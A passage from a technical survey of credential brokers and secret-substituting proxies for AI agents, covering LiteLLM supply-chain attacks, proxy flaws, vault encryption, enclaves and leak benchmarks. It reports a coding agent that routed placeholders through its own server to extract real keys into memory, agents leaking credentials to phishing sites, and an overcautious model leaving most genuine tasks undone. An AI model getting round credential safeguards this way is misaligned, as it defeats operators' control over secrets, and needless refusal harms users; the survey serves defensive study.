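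An intruder who steals the private key of the proxy's certificate authority can impersonate websites to every machine that trusts the authority, although the key doesn't unlock any stored secrets. According to 21st.dev's *Security & limits*, the company's sandboxes trust a root certificate that the company manages and installs when it builds the sandbox template. An intruder with the matching private key could therefore target many customers' sandboxes.

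Permission to change the proxy's rules, such as Daytona's lists of hosts, needs as much protection as the vault, because an intruder who has it can make the proxy send them secrets.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many companies run between their software and AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It stores the providers' keys and gives each user or agent a gateway key instead, so it's a broker for model keys.

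LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the company used while building its releases. The attackers apparently used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. Anyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could have received one of them, and so could anyone whose other software depended on LiteLLM.

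HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs automatically, so any Python program on the machine could start the malware. It searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

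Accounts differ on how long this lasted. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on March 24. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says PyPI blocked them at about 13:38, roughly three hours after the first upload. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) also gives 40 minutes but says the packages were deleted by 16:00. In its advice to users, LiteLLM treats any installation before 16:00 as suspect, which is the safest window to use.

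The size of the loss is also uncertain. Hartman cites an estimate that the attackers' whole campaign took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials from about 500,000 corporate identities. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. These figures count different things, so we can't use one to check another.

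Hartman uses the incident to argue for a credential broker, but it only partly supports that argument. The malware would have found no real keys if an agent had installed the malicious package in a sandbox that held only placeholders, but it could have taken the real keys if the operator had installed the package on the broker's machine. The attackers didn't need a flaw in the way LiteLLM inserts keys, because their code ran on the same machine and could read whatever was there.

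LiteLLM's official Docker image protected many users because it specified exact versions of the packages it needed and so didn't pick up the malicious ones.

### A second attack, through an agent platform

In October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again, this time through a system that holds credentials for agents. LiteLLM Agent Platform runs coding agents in sandboxes. BerriAI's *LiteLLM Agent Platform* says the sandboxes contain only placeholders such as `stub_github_a8f1`, while a vault holds the real keys.

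Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describe what happened:

1. On May 27, somebody at the company published a configuration file containing the master key to its own copy of the platform. The company soon noticed and removed the file, but it never revoked the master key.
2. On October 10, an intruder used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and gave access to every repository.
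3. The intruder used it to run code in the company's build system, which yielded more credentials, including two engineers' GitHub tokens.
4. On October 21, the intruder redirected the release system to a malicious copy of LiteLLM. They started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The malicious version, 1.107.0, stayed on PyPI for about two hours. Martin (2026) reports about 49,000 downloads in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to.

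*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malware in this version took credentials from across the machine and also the providers' keys from the broker's store, the LiteLLM proxy's database. The official Docker images were infected too. LiteLLM had begun signing its images after the March attack, but its own release system built and signed the malicious version, so checking the signature did not protect users.

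The October attack is better evidence about brokers for agents than the March one. A placeholder hides a token from the agent, but here the intruder entered with the platform's master key. The token was also far more powerful than the platform needed for opening pull requests, and one limited to that job would have given the intruder much less access.

### Flaws in the proxies themselves

In September 2026, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The research also found two flaws in the software. One let a caller open a session for agent tools with an invented token. The other, in a feature for custom safety checks, let a logged-in user run their own code with full control of the gateway. An intruder could then steal the credentials of the company's cloud account.

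Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reported flaws with similar consequences in October. According to Penligent, Obsidian Security found that an intruder could reach LiteLLM's master key, encryption key, database address and the providers' keys.

Because so many secrets pass through the proxy, ordinary bugs can also expose them. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that some custom safety checks caused it to log the Authorization header in plain text. Administrators could read the header in the spending logs, and so could anyone with access to the company's monitoring system.

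One failure involved no attacker. LiteLLM gave its own coding agent placeholders because the agent kept leaking keys into code and Slack messages. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *How we built a background agent to cover 30% of our backlog*, say the agent noticed the placeholders and set up its own server. It sent the placeholders there, the vault replaced them with the real keys, and the agent read the keys from its server and saved them to its memory. The vault allowed this because it had no destination binding, and the company then tied each credential to one host.

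Operators need to install fixes quickly, but a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents have made this risk worse because they can turn a fix into an attack before operators upgrade. In October it announced a private registry that supplies fixes for LiteLLM's most severe flaws before they reach operators who use only the public version.

### Separating decisions from credentials

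Hartman's CB4A proposal splits the broker into two components. One decides whether to allow a request and signs its approvals, but never handles credentials. The other obtains the credentials and acts only on those signed approvals.

The division limits what an intruder gains by breaking into one component. An intruder in the deciding component can't read any keys, but they can approve requests, so they may be able to have a credential issued to an agent they control. CB4A therefore requires a person to approve risky requests through a separate service. It also keeps the audit log where neither component can alter it, and stocks the vault with decoy credentials that set off an alarm if anyone uses them.

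An intruder in the component that delivers credentials gains more, because they can skip its check for a signed approval. A compromise of this component is the only one of Hartman's eleven listed threats rated critical. Under the proposal, the component should erase each long-lived credential from memory immediately after using it to create a short-lived token. It should also have no command shell and only limited network access. Hartman accepts that the credential must still be in memory for a moment.

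A substituting proxy has real credentials in memory more often than CB4A does, because it needs one for every request, while CB4A normally needs the long-lived credential once per token. On a busy proxy that serves many agents, some keys will nearly always be in memory.

### Encrypting the vault

Encryption protects a vault only if the decryption key is somewhere else. The usual arrangement has two layers:

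1. The vault encrypts each secret with its own random key.
2. A separate key service encrypts that random key with a master key, which never leaves the service.
3. When the broker needs a secret, it asks the service to decrypt the random key, uses it to decrypt the secret, and then discards both.

An attacker who steals the database or an old backup can't read the secrets in it. An attacker who controls the running broker can still ask the service to decrypt one secret after another, but the service can log these requests and limit their number. LiteLLM's encryption key is less well protected, since Obsidian found it on the same machine as the database address.

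A broker can also give up its permanent ability to decrypt secrets. Docker can store a reference to an entry in the password manager 1Password or in AWS Secrets Manager, and look up the key when the proxy needs it. A thief who copies Docker's store gets only the reference, but an intruder on the computer could still look up the key while the user is logged in to the password manager.

According to *Introducing any-llm managed platform*, Mozilla.ai's service for model keys encrypts each key in the user's browser before uploading it, and the company can't decrypt it. This protects users if somebody breaks into the company's servers. But the user's device has to decrypt the key before using it, so an agent running there might be able to read it. This design also wouldn't suit a broker that has to insert keys overnight, because the broker must be able to decrypt them without the user.

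### Short-lived credentials behind the broker

The credentials a broker inserts can themselves be short-lived. In the October attack, the intruder took the GitHub token eleven days before the malicious release. A token that lasted an hour would have been useless by then, although the intruder could have fetched a new one as long as the master key worked.

The broker also needs a long-lived credential, such as a refresh token, to obtain the short-lived tokens. Operators gain the most protection by keeping this credential on a different machine from the proxy, as OpenShell does for Microsoft email. An attacker who breaks into the proxy then gets only tokens that soon expire.

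### Everything else the proxy reads

An intercepting proxy decrypts whole requests, so it can read the user's prompts, the model's answers and any files the agent sends. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the proxy can also change them. A malicious proxy could alter a shell command in the model's answer, and the agent would run it on the developer's computer. It could also replace the name of a software package with the name of a malicious one. If the proxy tampered with answers only occasionally, a few test requests wouldn't reveal it.

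An operator can reduce this risk by decrypting only traffic that needs a credential and by keeping prompts and responses out of the logs. Neither measure helps with traffic to the model provider, which usually needs a key and contains the most private data.

### Running the proxy in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues' answer is to run part of the proxy in an enclave, an area of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. Their system, AEGIS, is for gateways to AI models. It works like this:

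1. The operator publishes the source code of the part that runs in the enclave. The user, or the user's coding agent, reviews it, builds the program and records its hash.
2. At the start of a session, a small program next to the agent asks the enclave for a statement, signed by the hardware, of which program it is running. If the hash is wrong, the agent's request isn't sent.
3. If the hash is right, the request goes to the enclave in encrypted form. Software outside the enclave chooses an account and supplies the provider's key.
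4. The enclave adds the key to a header, sends the body unchanged to one of a fixed set of providers, and returns the response.

Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of attack by a malicious operator. All four worked against an ordinary gateway and failed against AEGIS. The cost was small:

| Request | Median added delay |
|---|---|
| Small, ordinary process | 3.7 ms |
| Small, AEGIS | 5.7 ms |
| 1 MB, AEGIS | 52 ms |
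| 4 MB, AEGIS | 183 ms |

Opening a session takes another 12 ms. A call to a model takes about a second, so users wouldn't notice the delay on small requests.

However, AEGIS doesn't solve the problem of concentrated secrets. It protects prompts and responses, but stores the providers' keys outside the enclave, where an intruder can take them. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting these keys with one that only the enclave holds. An agent's broker would need this extension. It would also have to either overwrite headers instead of replacing placeholders in bodies, or run more code in the enclave. The trusted part of AEGIS is practical to review because it has only 851 lines.

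The hardware also proves only which program is running, not whether it is safe. Users who don't want to review every update can accept any version signed with a key they trust. LiteLLM's October release would have passed such a signature check.

### When the proxy fails

If every request must go through the proxy, a proxy failure stops every agent that depends on it. In April 2026, LiteLLM's proxy could freeze for 30 to 120 seconds when it lost its database connection. Kubernetes treated the freeze as a crash and shut the proxy down, which turned a brief database fault into a full outage.

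A security measure contributed to another failure in September. LiteLLM had started masking credentials in its records of failed requests, and a bug in this change made the records roughly double in size with each retry. When one customer's model provider and a supporting database were failing at the same time, one process grew to 61 GB and the proxies crashed repeatedly.

During an outage, an operator may be tempted to put the real keys into the sandboxes to get the agents working again. Hartman treats this kind of pressure as a serious threat. CB4A issues no credentials if the deciding component, the vault or the audit log is unavailable. It has an emergency override that two people must authorise. The override expires after 30 minutes by default, is logged and must be reviewed afterwards.

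LiteLLM relaxed a control on releases under similar pressure in the week of the October attack. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the company's office. To publish fixes faster, the company temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release, and the intruder had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the intruder remove the control anyway.

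A second proxy on another machine is a better fallback than putting real keys in the sandbox, provided it doesn't depend on the same database. An operator who does use real keys should replace them once the proxy is working again, because copies may remain in the agent's logs and in snapshots of the sandbox.

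## What tests have found

The people who built these systems ran most of the published tests. None compares placeholders with real keys on realistic agent tasks, though several provide partial evidence.

### Corvic's sixteen probes

On September 27, 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Security Vault, a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. Code in Corvic's sandbox specifies a "connector" instead of holding a placeholder. A connector is a stored record that ties a credential to one host, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that host.

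The team ran two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Five probes checked whether the vault inserted a credential only for its own host. Ten more, two per topic, covered environment variables, files, disclosure to other hosts, the code's view of the credential, and cloud metadata services. The last checked that a connector worked. The team set the expected result of each probe in advance, and all 16 results matched.

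The code found no credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. Requests to the addresses where Amazon and Google machines can get cloud credentials timed out after six seconds. The code inspected its GitHub request before sending it and found no Authorization header, yet the login succeeded.

That successful login was the positive control. Without it, the clean results could have come from a sandbox with no network connection, or from a vault that never inserted anything. The negative controls were requests to hosts that shouldn't get the credential. OpenAI's API returned a missing-authentication error, even while the GitHub connector was attached. Three echo services (httpbin, Postman Echo and httpbingo) sent back the requests they had received, which contained no credential.

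The echo results are limited evidence that the vault withheld the GitHub token from httpbin, because it could have sent the token and then scrubbed it from the response. The code would have received the same clean answer either way. OpenAI's error is stronger evidence, because a GitHub token would probably have produced an error about an invalid key instead of a missing one. The team could have settled this by sending requests to its own server and reading the log.

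All three echo services were also outside the connectors' hosts, so the study doesn't show what happens when an approved host repeats a credential.

Kenney and colleagues also note that they didn't test redirects, DNS rebinding, OAuth refresh, MCP sessions, browser tools or an approved service under an attacker's control. They didn't repeat the trials or run many at once, and they didn't check how the vault encrypts secrets or separates customers. The probes were fixed code, so they can't show what a model would do under attack.

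### The connector that didn't work

The FRED connector failed to log in. FRED requires its key in the query string, as `api_key`, but the connector's settings put the key in an Authorization header. FRED returned a 400 error for the unset variable.

The mistake exposed nothing. A substituting proxy that scans query strings would have prevented it, because the agent's own software would have put the placeholder in the right place.

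The FRED failure also weakens the first experiment. Without a successful login, its clean results don't show that the vault inserted the FRED key at all, so the case for host binding depends on the GitHub experiment. Kenney and colleagues scored the connectors' function separately from security, so the 16 results exclude the FRED failure. But they include the GitHub connector's success, which makes the perfect score look a little better than it should.

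### Before-and-after risk scores

The risk scores mentioned earlier, for pasted secrets and over-privileged connections, belong to a set of eight, each with a maximum of 25:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through outside content | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
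| Connector with too many privileges | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the authors' judgments, so a fall from 25 to 4 doesn't mean the danger is six times smaller. The score for misconfiguration looks low, given that one of the two connectors in the study was misconfigured.

Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault, which would measure the remaining risk instead of estimating it.

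### Nine agents at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. On March 11, 2026, an audit agent with access to all nine machines reported four serious findings on three of them. One machine's shell start-up file contained 12 API keys, including a GitHub token, and another start-up file contained a key for AWS's model service. The other two findings were configuration files full of credentials, readable by every account on the machine.

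The company fixed all four problems that day by removing the keys from the start-up files and tightening file permissions. The paper doesn't mention replacing the exposed keys. Less serious findings, such as tokens in scattered `.env` files, remained open.

The paper's long-term answer to these findings is the credential sidecar, which keeps keys out of the agent's container so that they can't be exposed there. The abstract presents the sidecar as deployed, but the description of the machines lists it as part of a "current migration target". The paper reports no second audit, attack or count of broken tools after the sidecar's introduction, so the claim that it "eliminates" this class of exposure is based on its design rather than on tests.

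The delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds reported in the paper comes from gVisor, the software that isolates the containers, not from the sidecar. The paper also describes a 90-day deployment, but only 36 days separate the first machine image from the audit.

### With and without a broker

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It compares a broker with two setups that gave the agent its secrets directly. With the broker, the agent asks permission for a narrowly defined action, and the broker carries it out with the real credential. The agent gets neither a key nor a placeholder.

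When prompts asked for an API key, both direct setups revealed it every time and the CapSeal setup never did. All three setups completed every harmless task. The results confirm that the broker kept the key away from the agent. However, the test used fixed prompts and scripted runs, so the 100% leak rate doesn't measure how often a model would reveal a key in a real attack.

In another test, attempts to use the credential at a forbidden host or path, or for a forbidden SSH command, failed in every setup, including the unprotected ones. Attempts to extract an SSH key also failed in every setup, so neither result can show whether the broker helped.

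### Added delay

Several projects have measured parts of the delay. AI Agent Assembly's *Performance Benchmark Baseline* times the work inside a proxy. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that issues a temporary credential for each change an agent makes to a company's cloud systems.

| Source | What it timed | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Assembly | Intercepting one request, with credential redaction | 0.004 ms |
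| Jin and colleagues | HTTP request through the broker | 0.149 ms |
| Jin and colleagues | SSH command through the broker | 0.208 ms |
| *Sovereign Execution Broker* | Issuing a Kubernetes token | 12.1 ms |
| *Sovereign Execution Broker* | Issuing temporary AWS keys | 46.7 ms |

The first three figures are tiny compared with a model call. But Jin and colleagues used local servers and left out the SSH login. An agent's proxy may also have to open a second TLS connection, contact a vault or send the request through a distant gateway.

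Issuing credentials takes longer, and the slowest 1% of AWS requests took more than 158 ms. AWS also began to refuse requests once the prototype passed about 240 a second. A broker can avoid most of this by reusing each set of keys until it expires, which for AWS is at least 15 minutes. (The text of *Sovereign Execution Broker* also gives 105.2 ms for the AWS step, but its breakdown only adds up with 46.7.)

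There seems to be no published measurement of a whole agent task with and without an intercepting, secret-substituting proxy.

### How many services work

Nobody appears to have published the share of services or tools that work through such a proxy either. The nearest figures, cited by Ganesan, are that 88% of MCP servers need credentials and about half use fixed keys. They don't separate keys sent in a header from keys used to calculate a signature.

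It is also unknown how many programs use certificate pinning. The sproxy manual lists it as a limit but gives no estimate. It would be useful to test the most popular command-line tools and client libraries and record whether each works immediately, after extra setup or not at all.

### Can models work with fake values?

The best evidence here concerns a slightly different problem. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, hide keys, file paths and other private details from the model provider. A program on the user's computer replaces them before each model call, then restores them in the model's commands. The researchers gave four models the same 200 tasks:

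| What the model received | Tasks completed, by model |
|---|---|
| Real values | 93.5–100% |
| Generic labels | 2.5% |
| Labels with a type and an identifier | 20.5–38.5% |
| SlotGuard's substitutes, which keep a value's useful structure | 89.5–100% |

A model given only "PATH" can't determine which file to open, so much of this difference may come from paths. In a much smaller test that separated the effect of paths from that of keys, SlotGuard completed ten of 12 tasks with a small model, but only six without its realistic substitutes for keys. This is weak evidence that placeholders work better when they imitate real keys.

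The effect is probably smaller in a sandbox, where the model can write `$GITHUB_TOKEN` without seeing its value. Xia and Park didn't test that case, and no product maker seems to have published results on how well agents complete tasks with its placeholders.

A leak test of SlotGuard shows why it's better to keep a key out of the sandbox than to hide it afterwards. Typed labels missed 200 of 852 planted credentials, and all 200 had been split into parts. SlotGuard's full version, which links related pieces of text, caught all 852.

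### Attacks on agents with credentials

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models without a broker. The researchers gave the models made-up passwords and personal details, then asked them to log in to fictional websites. Half of the links were phishing attempts. The models gave information to the phishing sites in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases, and failed to submit a login at up to 13.7% of the genuine sites.

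More caution can reduce leaks, but it can also keep an agent from doing its job. When the task was to sort an inbox, Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but it left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone. It also leaked information 90.6% of the time when asked to log in at the right hostname over an unencrypted connection.

Ahmed and colleagues didn't test placeholders, but a proxy that inserts passwords only into encrypted requests to listed hosts should stop the password leaks without making the model more hesitant. A proxy that changes only headers would break the genuine logins, because websites usually receive passwords in the request body. Proxies of this kind would protect the personal details only if the operator replaced those with placeholders too.

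Fake credentials can also help detect attacks. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) put fake credentials in the model's context and kept the real ones in the program that runs its tools. Scanning the model's answers for the fake ones detected 30% of attacks, with no false alarms. The scan didn't cover tool calls, where a coding agent would normally use a placeholder.

There appears to be no published independent penetration test of a secret-substituting proxy for agents. Kenney and colleagues list such a test as future work. Outside researchers found flaws in LiteLLM, a gateway for model keys, but they didn't test whether an agent could turn a placeholder into the real secret.

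### A test that would settle more

A better test would run the same agents, tasks and attacks in three setups: with real keys, with placeholders for those keys, and with placeholders for keys that have only the permissions each task needs. The designs predict different results for different attacks:

| Attack | Real keys | Placeholders | Placeholders and narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the GitHub token to the attacker's server | Works if the agent complies | Yields a worthless string | Yields a worthless string |
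| Publish a private repository using the agent's own access | Works if the agent complies | Works if the agent complies | Fails if the key can't read that repository |
| Upload files to an approved service with the attacker's key | Works if the agent complies | Works unless the proxy replaces or rejects the key | Same as with placeholders |

A fourth setup, with real keys and narrow permissions, would be worth the extra effort. Without it, a good result in the third setup wouldn't show how much of the benefit came from the placeholders.

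The testers should run both the attacker's server and at least one approved service that repeats what it receives. They could then check the logs for a real key, even if the proxy had scrubbed the response. They should also test whether any stolen string works from another computer, and count damage done through the proxy separately from stolen keys.

Each attack needs a harmless counterpart, as in CredLeakBench, so that a system can't score well by refusing everything. The tasks should include cases that are hard for a proxy, such as a large upload to AWS, a database login and a `git push`. Testers should record how long each task takes and how often an agent mistakes a placeholder for a missing key and asks the user for the real one.

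The number of runs matters because the interesting failures may be rare. Jin and colleagues saw no unauthorised use, but their margin of error allows a rate of up to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 runs without a failure. By the same formula, lowering that limit to 0.1% would take nearly 4,000 such runs. Some of the runs should involve attackers who know how the proxy works and can adapt after each attempt, since a fixed list of prompts mostly tests whether the proxy stops attacks its designers expected.
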